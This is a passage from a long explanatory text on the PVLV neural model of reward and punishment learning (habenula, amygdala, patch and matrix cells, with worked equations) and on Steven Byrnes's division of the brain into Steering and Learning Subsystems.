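|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward comes, not expected | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1.00 |
| Reward comes, partly expected | 0.30 | 0.51 | 1 | −0.49 |
| Reward comes, fully expected | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward omitted, partly expected | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0 | 0.51 |
| Reward omitted, fully expected | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

In the last two rows the habenula is above its resting rate, so the dopamine cells pause, and the pause is deeper when the expectation was stronger. In the third row the habenula has no effect on the dopamine cells, but food still excites them directly, so something else must cancel the burst when the reward is fully expected. In the model, patch cells do this by directly inhibiting the dopamine cells.

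The patch cells need two routes because preventing a burst and causing a pause require different timing. Inhibition has to begin slightly before the food arrives to prevent a burst, while a pause for missing food can begin only after the food was due. The direct inhibition also cannot push the dopamine signal below its resting level, so only the route through the habenula can cause a pause.

The dopamine cells also follow a fixed rule. They take the largest of three excitatory signals (the reward, the PPTg's output and any release from the habenula's inhibition), then subtract the direct inhibition from the patch cells and any pause the habenula is causing. Mollick and colleagues leave the biological basis of this calculation to future research.

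### Recordings from the habenula

The example follows the pattern that Matsumoto and Hikosaka (2007) found in rhesus monkeys and reported in *Lateral habenula as a source of negative reward signals in dopamine neurons*. They recorded habenula and dopamine cells while the monkeys looked towards a target on a screen. The monkeys earned a reward for looking at targets on one side but not the other. The rewarded side switched from time to time, so on the first trial after a switch the monkey received an unexpected reward or missed an expected one.

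Activity in the habenula stayed flat when a predicted reward arrived and rose when a predicted reward was missing. The rise came before the dopamine cells slowed down, so it could have caused the slowdown.

The flat response is weaker support for the model than it looks. A gain of 1.7 makes the reward and the expectation balance, and the simulation would not have matched the recording with a very different value. A flat line could also mean that neither signal reaches the habenula when the reward is predicted. Silencing the patch cells after training could help to separate these explanations. Mollick and colleagues predict that this would bring back the burst to expected food and weaken the pause when food is missing. If the flat line is a balance, food should then also lower the habenula's activity again. The recording does support the need for a separate route for cancelling the burst,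 since a habenula at its resting rate cannot cancel it.

There is also evidence for the route that learned signals take in the model, from the ventral striatum to the habenula through the pallidum, a neighbouring structure that receives much of the striatum's output. Hong and Hikosaka (2013), in *Diverse sources of reward value signals in the basal ganglia nuclei*, stimulated parts of the pallidum in awake monkeys, which excited habenula cells about 5 milliseconds later. Stimulating the striatum excited habenula cells at some sites, inhibited them at others and had no effect at the rest. The model needs each type of striatal cell to have a particular effect on the habenula, either raising or lowering its activity, and Mollick and colleagues chose the effects that make the calculation work. The mixed results from the striatum are compatible with their choices but don't confirm them.

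Work in mice supports the distinction between direct and learned signals. Wang, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Learning shapes the aversion and reward responses of lateral habenula neurons*, found that pain, bitter tastes and attacks by other mice strongly excited the habenula, while sucrose inhibited it. Cues acquired similar effects only through conditioning. A cue for something unpleasant began to excite the habenula within a few trials, but a cue for sucrose inhibited it only after long training and with a high chance of reward. Sucrose also often caused a rebound of excitation after the initial inhibition, which the model's summing rule would not produce. The experiment shows that responses to cues are learned, but it doesn't confirm the model's assumption that this learning happens only in the ventral striatum.

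The pain input may also be less direct than in the model. Mollick and colleagues cite excitatory connections to the habenula from the spinal cord and related structures. However, Li, Pullmann and Jhou (2019), in *Valence-encoding in the lateral habenula arises from the entopeduncular region*, found that part of the habenula's response to footshock in rats depends on the entopeduncular nucleus, the rodent counterpart of part of the pallidum. Damaging this nucleus partly reduced a marker of cell activity that shocks normally produce in the habenula, and temporarily silencing it weakened the habenula's responses to good and bad events. Because the damage removed only part of the shock response, a direct pain input could well exist alongside the route through the pallidum. But the model's clean separation, in which outcomes arrive directly and only learned signals come through the pallidum, is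 probably too simple.

Pain signals can also bypass the habenula. The parabrachial nucleus sends some fibres directly to the rostromedial tegmental nucleus, which could make dopamine cells pause without any change in the habenula. The model can't represent this route separately because it combines the habenula and the rostromedial tegmental nucleus into one unit.

A later experiment shows that the habenula's response to a cue depends on the alternatives. Matsumoto and Hikosaka (2009), in *Representation of negative motivational value in the primate lateral habenula*, trained monkeys in two settings. In one, cues predicted a reward with a probability of 100, 50 or 0 per cent. In the other, cues predicted an unpleasant puff of air with the same three probabilities. The habenula responded most strongly to the worst cue in each setting: the cue for no reward in the first and the cue for a certain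 air puff in the second. The special case in the summing rule covers this kind of result by letting a cue for no reward act like a cue for punishment. The model still has to learn which cue is which, in the matrix cells of the ventral striatum.

### Why expected punishment never cancels completely

A fully expected reward eventually causes no dopamine burst, but a fully expected punishment continues to cause a pause. Mollick and colleagues built this difference into the model by multiplying the expectation of punishment by a factor below 1 before it reaches the habenula. They do not give its value in the paper, so take 0.6 as an illustration, with a punishment of 1 and a patch activity of 1:

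Punishment arrives as expected: H = 1 − 0.6 = 0.4

Expected punishment does not arrive: H = 0 − 0.6 = −0.6

In the first case, the habenula stays above its resting rate, and the dopamine cells still pause. Further training can't remove the pause because patch activity has already reached its maximum. In the second case, the habenula falls below its resting rate, which allows a small dopamine burst, called a relief burst. Under this rule, the factor that preserves the pause also limits the relief burst.

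The main evidence comes from dopamine recordings that Matsumoto and Hikosaka also published in 2009. After extensive training with a cue that was always followed by an air puff, many dopamine cells still paused when the puff came. The monkeys had probably finished learning by then. But the recordings don't establish that a fixed factor sets the limit, because they would look the same if the learned expectation itself stopped short of the full value of the punishment.

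Mollick and colleagues also give a functional reason for the difference. Once an animal expects a reward, it can safely stop learning from it and look for something better, whereas a painful event remains worth avoiding however predictable it is. This explains why evolution might have favoured this arrangement, but it is not evidence about how the brain produces it.

The result also applies only to dopamine cells that pause for punishments. A smaller number seem to burst instead, and the model includes a separate unit for them, which the habenula excites. Nothing else in the model uses that unit's output. Mollick and colleagues included it largely for illustration and caution that some of the cells it represents may not release dopamine.

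Recordings show small but real relief bursts, and the model's simulations reproduce them. However, a model rebuilt literally from the printed rules would not produce them. The rule for the dopamine cells represents relief as a negative number, then picks the largest of that number and two others that are never below zero, so it never picks relief. The printed version presumably leaves out a change of sign.

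It is still unclear whether animals can learn from such small bursts. In studies that Mollick and colleagues cite, dopamine release in the ventral striatum predicted whether rats would avoid a shock. Stimulating the ventral tegmental area at the moment of escape improved avoidance learning, and stimulating the habenula made it worse. The model predicts both results, although artificial stimulation may well produce a stronger signal than natural relief.

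## What the 2020 model learns in the amygdala and ventral striatum

Training changes five sets of connections in the 2020 model. Three enter the amygdala, where cues connect to the basolateral and central parts, and context (the surroundings) connects to the basolateral cells that learn when an outcome fails to occur. The other two enter the ventral striatum, where a timing signal connects to the patch cells and cues connect to the matrix cells. All five end on cells that the modellers have already assigned to one of the eight outcomes, which limits what the model can learn.

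### From cues to the amygdala

Mollick and colleagues use one learning rule throughout the amygdala. For a connection from a cue to a cell that represents food, the rule is:

Equation 1: Δw = ε × x₋₁ × (1 + |δ|) × (y* − y₋₁)

Equation 2: y* = g(n + γ × f(δ) × y)

In equation 1, Δw is the change in the connection's weight, ε is the learning rate, and x₋₁ and y₋₁ are the activities of the cue and the food cell one time step (100 milliseconds) earlier. The dopamine signal δ is positive for a burst and negative for a pause, and |δ| is its size. The term y* is the food cell's present activity after dopamine has acted on it.

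Equation 2 gives y*. In it, n is the cell's excitatory input, y is its activity, and γ is a gain that varies by cell type. The function f(δ) rises with dopamine in D1 cells and falls with it in D2 cells. The function g converts the total into an activity level.

Suppose food follows the light for the first time. The light was on one step earlier, so x₋₁ is 1, and the food cell was silent, so y₋₁ is 0. The food raises the cell's input to 0.8 through its fixed connection and causes a dopamine burst of 1. Let ε and γ both be 0.1, let f(δ) equal δ, and let g leave its input unchanged. Then:

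y* = 0.8 + 0.1 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.88

Δw = 0.1 × 1 × (1 + 1) × (0.88 − 0) = 0.176

As the weight grows over further trials, the light begins to activate the food cell before the food comes, so the difference between y* and y₋₁ shrinks and learning slows. This works much like the delta rule, with the cell's present activity in place of the reward and its earlier activity in place of the expectation.

This trial doesn't change the light's connection to a cell for water, however large the burst. The cell is silent both before and after the food arrives, so the difference in its activity is zero.

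Taken literally, equation 1 would also undo half of what the food cell learned. When the light and the food go off together, the cell's activity drops from 0.88 to 0, while the light's activity one step earlier is still 1. Dopamine is at its resting level, so δ is 0, the factor 1 + |δ| is 1, and the weight falls by 0.088, half of what it had gained. According to Mollick and colleagues, the weight doesn't fall because learning requires some dopamine, but the factor 1 + |δ| allows learning even when δ is 0. The software presumably gives dopamine more influence than the printed equation does.

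Cues reach the central amygdala directly as well as through the basolateral part, and the direct connections follow the same rule. Mollick and colleagues think these connections are why animals with basolateral damage can still learn simple associations between a cue and food.

### Context and the extinction cells

If the food stops coming, the animal gradually stops responding to the light, which psychologists call extinction. In the 2007 model, extinction was unlearning, in which the weight that had gone up came back down. The 2020 model leaves most of that weight in place and trains a separate group of cells, the extinction cells, to counteract its effect. These are the "no food" cells that can learn only while the model predicts food.

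Herry and colleagues found cells of this kind in the basolateral amygdala in 2008. These cells responded more strongly to a cue as an expected punishment repeatedly failed to follow it. They received connections from the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which helps tie extinction to the surroundings in which it occurred, whereas the cells that had learned the original association did not.

The model's extinction cells therefore learn from context units instead of cue units. Each context unit stands for a particular cue in a particular setting, such as the light in room B. When food fails to follow the light in room B, dopamine pauses. A pause raises activity in D2 cells, so by equations 1 and 2 it strengthens the connection from the active context unit to the "no food" cells. The next time the light comes on in room B, those cells inhibit the food cells. The original learning survives extinction.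 Users can check this by running the software and inspecting the weights, as described in the guide from O'Reilly and colleagues, because the weights from the light to the food cells are still strong.

This arrangement explains why extinguished responses return in other places, an effect called renewal. An animal that learns in room A and undergoes extinction in room B will respond again if it returns to A. It will also respond in a third room, C, where it has never seen the light. Even if learning and extinction both took place in A, some responding returns when the animal is tested in B. In the model, each change of room activates a context unit that has no learned connection to the "no food" cells, so nothing inhibits the food cells.

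The model learns where food fails to come, but its wiring already makes failures depend on place more than successes do, because information about context reaches only the extinction cells. Mollick and colleagues call this an intentional oversimplification. Herry and colleagues found that the hippocampus, which also carries information about surroundings, connects to the cells that learn the original association. Without such a connection, the model should respond no more strongly in the original room than in a new one, although in animals renewal does seem to be somewhat stronger in the original room.

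Animals usually relearn an extinguished association faster than they first learned it. The model does too, partly because the original weights are still there and partly because the modellers set the extinction cells' weights to decline quickly. Ricker and Bouton found in 1996 that long extinction training after brief conditioning can instead make relearning slower in animals.

Extinction cells for food learn from dopamine pauses, which depend on structures outside the amygdala. The patch cells have to signal that food is expected, and the habenula has to trigger a pause when the food doesn't arrive. Mollick and colleagues predict that silencing the patch cells or blocking the habenula's response would impair extinction even in an animal with an intact amygdala and prefrontal cortex.

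### Patch cells and matrix cells

Patch cells learn when a particular outcome is due. Their rule is:

Equation 3: Δw = ε × f(δ) × x × max(y, b)

Here x is the activity of a timing unit, y is the patch cell's activity, and b is the signal from the amygdala cells for the same outcome. Because max(y, b) is the larger of y and b, the amygdala can start the learning before the patch cell can fire.

Suppose the light already activates the amygdala's food cells at 0.8 and food arrives with a full burst of 1. The timing unit for that moment is active at 1, and the patch cell for food is still silent. With a learning rate of 0.1:

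Δw = 0.1 × 1 × 1 × max(0, 0.8) = 0.08

For the water patch cell, y and b are both zero, so its weight does not change.

The circuit subtracts expected from actual reward, so Equation 3 doesn't include that step. As the patch cell's response grows, it inhibits the dopamine cells more strongly, and their burst at the food shrinks. When the burst is gone, δ is zero and learning stops. This rule takes its error from the dopamine signal that the patch cells help to set, whereas the 2007 rule for PVi calculated its error within the equation.

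Since patch cells depend on the amygdala's signal, Mollick and colleagues predict that the burst at the cue will grow before the burst at the food begins to shrink. Effects that rely on the cue's burst, such as second-order conditioning, should also appear earlier in training than effects that rely on a pause when food is missing. The February 2026 experiment, in which responses to the cue emerged long before dips for missing rewards, fits this order but doesn't show that the amygdala's signal causes it.

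Matrix cells respond when a cue comes on, but the outcome that should train them comes later. They bridge the gap with a trace, a temporary mark on each connection that was recently in use:

Equation 4: tr = x × y

Equation 5: Δw = ε × f(δ) × tr

The trace tr is the cue's activity multiplied by the matrix cell's. It stays on the connection until the next burst or pause converts it into a change in weight, and then it disappears. If the cue's activity is 1 and the matrix cell's is 0.5, the trace is 0.5. A burst of 0.6 two steps later increases the weight onto a D1 cell by 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.03, and a pause of the same size decreases it by 0.03. For a D2 cell, the directions are reversed.

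The trace has good experimental support. Yagishita and colleagues (2014) and Fisher and colleagues (2017) found that dopamine can change connections onto striatal cells if it arrives roughly 50 to 2,000 milliseconds after the cells were active. The printed equations are less clear about how a matrix cell begins to learn, since an untrained cell has no activity and would leave no trace. Mollick and colleagues write that the amygdala's signal starts the learning, as it does for patch cells, but equation 4 has no term for that signal.

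### A cue can learn only which outcomes it predicts

With 12 cues and eight outcomes, there are 96 pairs that the model could learn. Training sets the strength of each pair, but it cannot divide food into two kinds, merge food with water or make a cue such as a light an outcome in its own right. No pair is favored before training, because every cue has connections to the cells for every outcome. What the light comes to predict depends entirely on which of those cells are active after it.

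Separate channels let the model explain learning that a model tracking only value cannot. Suppose an animal has learned that a light predicts chocolate milk. The experimenter then adds a tone to the light and delivers vanilla milk, which the animal likes exactly as much. In a value-only model, the animal expected 1 and received 1, so the error is zero and the tone should remain blocked, meaning the animal learns nothing about it. Yet animals sometimes do learn about the tone, an effect psychologists call unblocking by identity.

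PVLV learns about the tone because the error arises within each channel. Just before the milk arrives, the light activates the chocolate cells at, say, 0.8, while the vanilla cells are silent. If chocolate milk comes, the chocolate cells' activity hardly changes, so equation 1 barely changes the tone's connection to them. If vanilla milk comes, the vanilla cells jump from 0 to 0.8 and the tone's connection to them grows.

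Mollick and colleagues also trace the effect through dopamine. When vanilla replaces chocolate, both sets of cells are active at once, and the amygdala's total for reward rises from 0.8 to about 1.6. The brainstem relay passes this increase on to the dopamine cells, which respond only to their largest excitatory input. The increase therefore has an effect only if the model's gains make it larger than the milk's own signal. In the simulation, the tone comes to trigger a clear dopamine burst. The light triggers a bigger burst than before because it now predicts both flavours, although only one followed it on any one trial.

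Two results from 2017 support the role of dopamine. Takahashi and colleagues found that dopamine cells respond to unexpected changes in the features of a reward, and Chang and colleagues found that blocking those responses prevented animals from learning about such changes. But Mollick and colleagues say that unblocking by identity is not observed consistently, and other researchers have attributed it to a change in attention.

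The example also shows why the model's channels are unlikely to match innate ones. In the simulation, each kind of milk uses one of the four reward channels that exist before training. Evolution is very unlikely to have given rats separate channels for chocolate and vanilla milk. A rat probably has innate responses to sweetness, fat and calories, and learns to recognise the two flavours. Unblocking is therefore evidence that the brain represents outcomes in detail, but it does not show how much of that detail is present at birth.

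Ordinary blocking is incomplete in the model, as it seems to be in the brain. In 2001, Waelti and colleagues found that most dopamine cells ignored a blocked cue, but a minority responded to it. The model responds slightly to the blocked cue because food still adds a little to the activity of the food cells even when the light fully predicts it, and equation 1 passes some of this increase on to the added cue.

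### Pauses without punishment

Tobler, Dickinson and Schultz (2003), in *Coding of Predicted Reward Omission by Dopamine Neurons in a Conditioned Inhibition Paradigm*, showed that a cue can make dopamine cells pause even though nothing unpleasant has ever followed it. They taught monkeys that one cue predicted a reward, but that no reward would come if a second cue appeared with it. When they later presented the second cue alone, dopamine cells paused. Psychologists call a cue like the second one a conditioned inhibitor.

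Suppose the light predicts food and the tone signals that the food won't come. On a trial with both cues, the light leads the patch cells to expect food, and the dopamine cells pause when none arrives. The pause strengthens the connections from both cues to the D2 matrix cells for food, because both connections carry traces. With a trace of 0.5 and a pause of 0.9, each connection grows by 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.045. On other trials the light comes alone and food follows, so any dopamine burst weakens the light's connection to these cells again. The tone's connection isn't weakened in this way, so eventually the tone activates the D2 matrix cells as soon as it comes on. These cells raise activity in the habenula, which makes the dopamine cells pause.

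*The Role of the Lateral Habenula in Inhibitory Learning from Reward Omission*, a 2021 review, likewise describes the dips as spreading from the missing reward to the cues that predict its absence, and says the habenula probably plays a role. Mollick and colleagues cite a 2017 paper by Laurent, Wong and Balleine as early direct evidence for that role.

Experiments with conditioned inhibitors conflict with the simple delta rule. If the light's weight is 1, the tone's must be −1 for the two together to predict nothing. When the tone then comes alone and no food follows, the error is 0 − (−1) = 1. The rule therefore predicts a dopamine burst when food would have been due, and the loss of the tone's negative weight after enough such trials. Tobler and colleagues looked for the burst and did not find it. Other experiments had already shown that a conditioned inhibitor keeps its effect after repeated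 presentations on its own.

The model reproduces both results. The tone alone produces very little error when food would have been due, so almost nothing drives unlearning. The error is small partly because the modellers limited the habenula's ability to cause bursts. They set that limit to keep relief bursts small, but it also helps to explain this experiment.

The model matches the data less well when the tone appears with another cue that has separately come to predict food. In monkeys, adding a conditioned inhibitor to such a cue prevented the usual pause for the missing reward, as though the animals no longer expected one. *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* adds that a reward delivered after an inhibitor produced a strong burst, as would be expected if the inhibitor had led the animals to expect no reward. In the model, the tone cancels only part of the other cue's prediction,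 because some of the learning about missing food went to the light instead of the tone. Mollick and colleagues suggest that real animals may avoid this by paying more attention to the newer cue, which is the tone.

In conditioned inhibition, a learned signal can have the same effect on dopamine cells as a punishment. But the tone acquired that effect from a pause, the pause came from an expectation of food, and the expectation came from food's fixed connections. A model that had never received any outcome could not learn the first step.

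### Bursts that train another cue

The recordings from Tobler and colleagues show a sign of a second kind of learning. On average, the inhibitor caused a small burst just before the pause. This burst disappeared once the monkeys had learned that the reward cue no longer predicted anything, so the monkeys seem to have associated the inhibitor with that cue as well as with the missing reward.

This is second-order conditioning, which the 2007 model left outside its core so that a cue's burst could not reinforce itself. The 2020 model lets dopamine train the amygdala and prevents this self-reinforcement by imposing a minimum delay, as Hazy and colleagues had suggested. The delay comes from x₋₁, the activity of the cue one step earlier.

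Suppose a tone comes on at step 1 and a trained light at step 2, with no food. The light raises the activity of the food cells from 0 to 0.8 at step 2 and causes a burst of 0.8. Equation 2 gives y* as 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.86. Equation 1 then gives very different results for the two cues.

| Cue | Activity one step earlier | Change in weight at step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | 1 | 0.1 × 1 × 1.8 × 0.86 = 0.16 |
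| Light | 0 | 0.1 × 0 × 1.8 × 0.86 = 0 |

The burst that the light triggers doesn't increase the light's own weight, because the light was off one step earlier. By the next step, the light's earlier activity is 1, but the burst has ended and the food cells are hardly changing, so the weight stays almost the same. The tone came early enough for the burst to increase its weight.

The delay agrees with experiments on animals, which generally learn nothing about a cue that comes on less than about 50 milliseconds before the outcome. Many responses also become harder to learn when the gap exceeds about half a second, though some can be learned with a gap of several seconds. These behavioural results do not show that the limit lies in the amygdala. The direct measurements of dopamine's timing come from the striatum, and Mollick and colleagues offer them only as a proof of concept.

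The new mechanism also reduces the conflict between the 2007 simulation and the lesion results of Hatfield and colleagues, in which second-order conditioning survived damage to the central amygdala. In the 2020 model, learning about the tone takes place in the basolateral amygdala and depends on a rise in the activity of the food cells as well as on dopamine. Without a dopamine burst, equation 1 as printed would still give the tone a change of 0.1 × 1 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.08, half as much as before. But if learning requires dopamine, as the text says, some burst would have to reach the amygdala by another route.

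In the model, the tone connects to the food cells without going through the light, so unlearning the light should leave the tone's effect intact. This prediction usually holds when the cues come one after the other. When they come together, unlearning the light weakens the response to the tone, as Rescorla reported in 1982. Mollick and colleagues attribute this weakening to a link between the two cues in the cortex or hippocampus.

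However, the connection to the food cells does not fit the result of Rescorla's experiment, in which animals that no longer wanted the food kept responding to the second cue. If the cue worked by activating a representation of the food, they should have stopped. The 2020 model has no direct link between the tone and the response that could explain this. Equation 1 also does not limit learning to the second order, so a tone that activates the food cells should be able to train a third cue. The earlier version of PVLV instead predicted that conditioning beyond the second order would be weak or absent.

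Second-order conditioning is also somewhat irrational, because food never follows the tone. Yin, Barnet and Miller noted in 1994 that the tone excites responding early in training but becomes a conditioned inhibitor if training continues, provided that the light still predicts food on other trials. To reproduce this change, Mollick and colleagues had to keep the tone's input active until food would have been due. In an animal, a memory of the tone would presumably do this, but the model has no such memory, so they extended the input by hand.

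### The supplied timing signal

The modellers supply the entire timing signal. It has five units for every pair of a cue and an outcome, one for each time step, so the unit for "light, then food, three steps in" differs from the one for "light, then water, three steps in". A real animal couldn't distinguish these until it had learned what the light predicts. In O'Reilly and colleagues' software guide, a timing unit is already active when the first reward arrives.

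This signal belongs in a third category, *supplied*, which covers whatever the modellers control directly. It is not learned in the model, because training leaves it unchanged, but calling it hardwired would also be wrong, because the modellers think that the orbital frontal cortex acquires it through learning. The signals for food and shock are also supplied, even though some of the brain's responses to food and pain are very probably innate. The label therefore does not indicate whether a signal is learned or innate in the brain.

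Some of the model's results depend heavily on what the modellers supply. When more than about four seconds pass between a cue and its reward, dopamine cells still learn to burst at the cue, but they also keep bursting at the reward, even after long training. Mollick and colleagues reproduced this by weakening the timing signal for longer delays. They made a similar adjustment for differences between individual rats. Some rats, called sign-trackers, approach the cue itself, while goal-trackers go to where the food will arrive. In recordings by Flagel and colleagues, sign-trackers had a bigger dopamine response to the cue and almost none to the food, while goal-trackers continued to respond to the food. The modellers gave simulated sign-trackers a stronger timing signal and stronger connections from cues to matrix cells. These simulations show that PVLV's circuit would behave correctly if its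 inputs differed in the right way, but they can't explain why the inputs would differ.

Two other models place the source of timing inside striatal cells, which would respond at different delays after a cue, and Vitay and Hamker's model places it in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. Mollick and colleagues propose lesions as a test, because only their account seems to predict that damage to the orbital frontal cortex would disrupt timing. The source of timing would also affect how much of the system is innate, since a range of delays inside striatal cells could be built in, while a memory of which outcome is coming would have to be learned.

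### The model connection by connection

In the table, "fixed" means only that the weight is constant in the simulation.

| Connection or input | Status | Function |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and punishments | Supplied | Signal that an outcome has arrived |
| Cues | Supplied | Signal which of 12 cues is on |
| Context | Supplied | Signals which cue is on in which setting |
| Timing signal | Supplied | Marks the time since a cue for a particular outcome |
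| Outcomes to matching amygdala cells | Fixed | Teach those cells which cues come before the outcome |
| Outcomes to habenula and dopamine cells | Fixed | Cause bursts and pauses before any training |
| Cues to basolateral amygdala | Learned | Predict particular outcomes |
| Cues to central amygdala | Learned | Predict particular outcomes by a direct route |
| Context to extinction cells | Learned | Predicts where an expected outcome will fail to come |
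| Basolateral cells for an outcome to matching extinction cells | Fixed | Allow learning only about expected outcomes |
| Extinction cells to basolateral cells for outcomes | Fixed | Suppress the original prediction |
| Basolateral to central amygdala | Not stated; one-to-one | Passes on evidence for and against each outcome |
| Central amygdala, through the brainstem relay, to dopamine cells | Fixed | Causes bursts when the prediction of reward rises |
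| Basolateral amygdala to patch and matrix cells | Fixed | Confines learning to the matching outcome |
| Timing signal to patch cells | Learned | Predicts when an outcome is due |
| Cues to matrix cells | Learned | Lets cues raise or lower habenula activity |
| Patch cells for reward to dopamine cells | Fixed | Cancels the burst to an expected reward |
| Patch and matrix cells to habenula | Fixed | Conveys learned expectations and cue values |
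| Habenula to dopamine cells | Fixed | Causes pauses and weak relief bursts |
| Dopamine to amygdala and ventral striatum | Fixed | Determines whether bursts or pauses strengthen a cell's connections |

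## The proposal to divide the brain into a Steering Subsystem and a Learning Subsystem

PVLV's labels apply to connections in a program, while Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, sorts brain regions by whether they could do anything useful for an animal that had not yet learned anything. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, he calls the cortex and the other regions that learn from scratch the Learning Subsystem. Their first signals are no more likely to help the animal than random ones. The hypothalamus, the brainstem and a few smaller structures work from birth, and he calls them the Steering Subsystem because one of their jobs is to train the Learning Subsystem.

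### What counts as learning from scratch

Byrnes compares the Learning Subsystem to a blank flash drive and to an artificial neural network with random starting weights, whose output is useless until it is trained. His biological example is the hippocampus, which stores memories. Recalling the past is valuable, but a newborn has almost nothing to recall. He thinks the cortex, striatum and cerebellum are all memory systems in this sense, though some are very elaborate.

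The criterion concerns a region's outputs, so a region can meet it despite a large genetic contribution. It can have innate learning rules, innate wiring and a built-in tendency to find some patterns more easily than others. Convolutional networks, a standard design for recognising images, are designed to detect patterns among neighbouring pixels. They still learn from scratch, because they can't recognise a cat until training has adjusted their weights.

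A region that learns from scratch can produce behaviour that most people would call innate. Byrnes imagines a bird whose brainstem can judge whether a song sounds good but has no instructions for singing one. A learning system could learn to sing it by trial and error, and every bird of the species would end up singing much the same song.

Conversely, a hardwired circuit can change with experience, as the rat's appetite for salt does. Stagkourakis and colleagues found in 2020 that a circuit in the mouse hypothalamus makes the animal more aggressive after it keeps winning fights. Byrnes compares this to a counter in a computer program. In the January 2026 revision he calls such things "idiosyncratic mutable variables", a change of terms that he highlights in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*. He suggests two rough ways to tell them from learning algorithms. A learning algorithm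 may adjust hundreds or millions of parameters, while a fight counter may need only one. A learning algorithm would also probably work better with more parameters, whereas it is hard to say what a larger fight counter would be. He accepts that intermediate cases could exist, but says that the examples he has come across are clearly one or the other. Whether such variables account for all the learning in the hypothalamus is disputed.

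### Which regions go where

Byrnes estimates that the Learning Subsystem makes up more than 90 per cent of the human brain by volume. The cortex and striatum account for about 80 per cent and the cerebellum for about 10. He defines the cortex broadly to include the hippocampus and part of the amygdala, and the striatum to include the nucleus accumbens and another part of the amygdala. The amygdala and ventral striatum, the two structures where learning takes place in PVLV, are therefore both in the Learning Subsystem.

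The Steering Subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem, along with the habenula, the pineal gland and parts of the pallidum. Before July 2024, Byrnes assigned the whole telencephalon, the large front division of the brain, to the Learning Subsystem, which made up 96 per cent of the brain. He has since removed the pallidum from it, and also the thalamus, because the thalamus has other functions besides its main one of helping the cortex to learn and compute. He expects a few more exceptions.

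Byrnes's division resembles the old distinction between a "reptilian" brain and a newer, cleverer one, but he rejects the evolutionary history that distinction implies. The earliest vertebrates already had forerunners of both subsystems, and insects have a learning centre of their own, the mushroom body. The Learning Subsystem has since grown much more in some lineages than in others. The telencephalon makes up 22 per cent of a frog's brain, 51 per cent of a chicken's and 87 per cent of a human's.

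### Why each half needs the other

Mice run from an expanding dark shape overhead, which often means a bird is diving at them. A mouse's visual cortex may well learn to represent such shapes, but which cells do so depends on that mouse's experience and on how its connections happened to start. The genome therefore can't connect those cells to an escape circuit, but it can build a separate detector in the brainstem and connect that.

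Byrnes thinks this explains why mammals process vision in both the cortex and the superior colliculus of the midbrain. Taste is also processed in both the cortex and the medulla, the lowest part of the brainstem. Byrnes thinks a competent engineer would include this duplication, since hardwired reactions need sensory signals whose meaning stays the same throughout life. Some writers instead consider it a clumsy leftover of evolution.

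A learning system also needs an objective. In his January 2026 post, Byrnes gives the example of MuZero, a program that learns to play games from a reward signal. If the reward were always zero, he writes, MuZero would produce random outputs forever. He thinks human and squirrel cortex run broadly similar algorithms, and that squirrels learn to bury nuts while people learn to seek status largely because their steering subsystems reward different things.

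But the genome cannot attach a reward directly to a learned idea, for the same reason that it cannot connect the visual cortex to an escape circuit. Something has to link the ideas an individual happens to form to the limited set of signals that its hardwired circuits can use. Byrnes proposes that a kind of learned predictor does this.

### Learning to flinch and to salivate

Byrnes calls the basic unit a *short-term predictor*. It receives many context signals, which can come from almost anywhere in the brain, and one supervisory signal, which supplies the right answer slightly too late to be useful. Its function is to produce the supervisory signal earlier.

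Suppose somebody shouts "Fore!" on a golf course and half a second later a ball hits you in the face. The blow triggers a hardwired flinch, and the predictor receives a signal that a flinch was needed. It then strengthens its connections from the context signals that were active about 0.3 seconds earlier. After enough repetitions, the shout alone makes you flinch.

This is supervised learning, in which the teaching signal gives the output that would have been correct. In reinforcement learning, the signal shows only how well things went, so the learner has to find the better action by trial and error. Supervised learning is usually faster, and Byrnes expects evolution to have used it wherever the right answer is available in hindsight. An animal can have both the predictor and a hardwired detector for rapidly growing shapes. The detector would work for the first ball, while the predictor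 can use cues that no ancestor ever met, such as a low doorway in a particular house.

Salivation may need to start well before food reaches the mouth. *The “long-term predictor”, and TD learning*, the fifth post in Byrnes's series (revised in July 2024), describes a circuit that could make predictions such as "I'm likely to eat in the next 10 minutes". It puts a short-term predictor in a loop with the Steering Subsystem, which works as follows:

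1. The predictor receives its context signals and sends the Steering Subsystem a prediction about salivating.
2. If the Steering Subsystem has no strong evidence of its own, it uses the prediction, and saliva flows. Byrnes calls this "defer-to-predictor mode".
3. If it does have evidence, such as food on the tongue, it ignores the prediction and uses the evidence. This is "override mode".
4. Either way, the signal it used goes back to the predictor as the supervisory signal, and the predictor adjusts its earlier output towards it.

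For example, a light comes on at step 1, a feeder clicks at step 2 and food arrives at step 3, with each cue ending as the next event begins. Full salivation has a value of 1, and the predictor halves any error on each trial. Food on the tongue produces full salivation from the first trial.

| Trial | Salivation at the light | Salivation at the click | Salivation at the food |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
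| 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.94 | 1 |

On trial 1, the Steering Subsystem overrides the predictor when the food arrives, which trains the connection from the click. On trial 2, it defers to the predictor's output of 0.50 at the click. That signal goes back to the predictor and trains the connection from the light, which reaches 0.25 on trial 3. The light is never active just before the food, so its connection is trained only by the prediction at the click.

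This is the same backward spread as in temporal-difference learning, to which Byrnes says the circuit is closely related. PVLV avoids such chains because food trains the light's connection directly. The two models also respond differently when the food stops. In the circuit, if there is no food on trial 5, the response to the click falls to 0.47 on trial 6, but the response to the light rises to 0.81 because the click still predicted food on trial 5. The light's response begins to fall only on trial 7. In PVLV, the missing food acts directly on whatever cues are still active.

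Both circuits preserve a cue's value during the wait that follows it. If the light stays on and nothing else happens, the Steering Subsystem keeps deferring to the predictor, so the predictor's output becomes its own supervisory signal. The error is therefore zero, and the prediction doesn't change. In the 2007 version of PVLV, the PV filter protects the cue's value.

### Thought assessors

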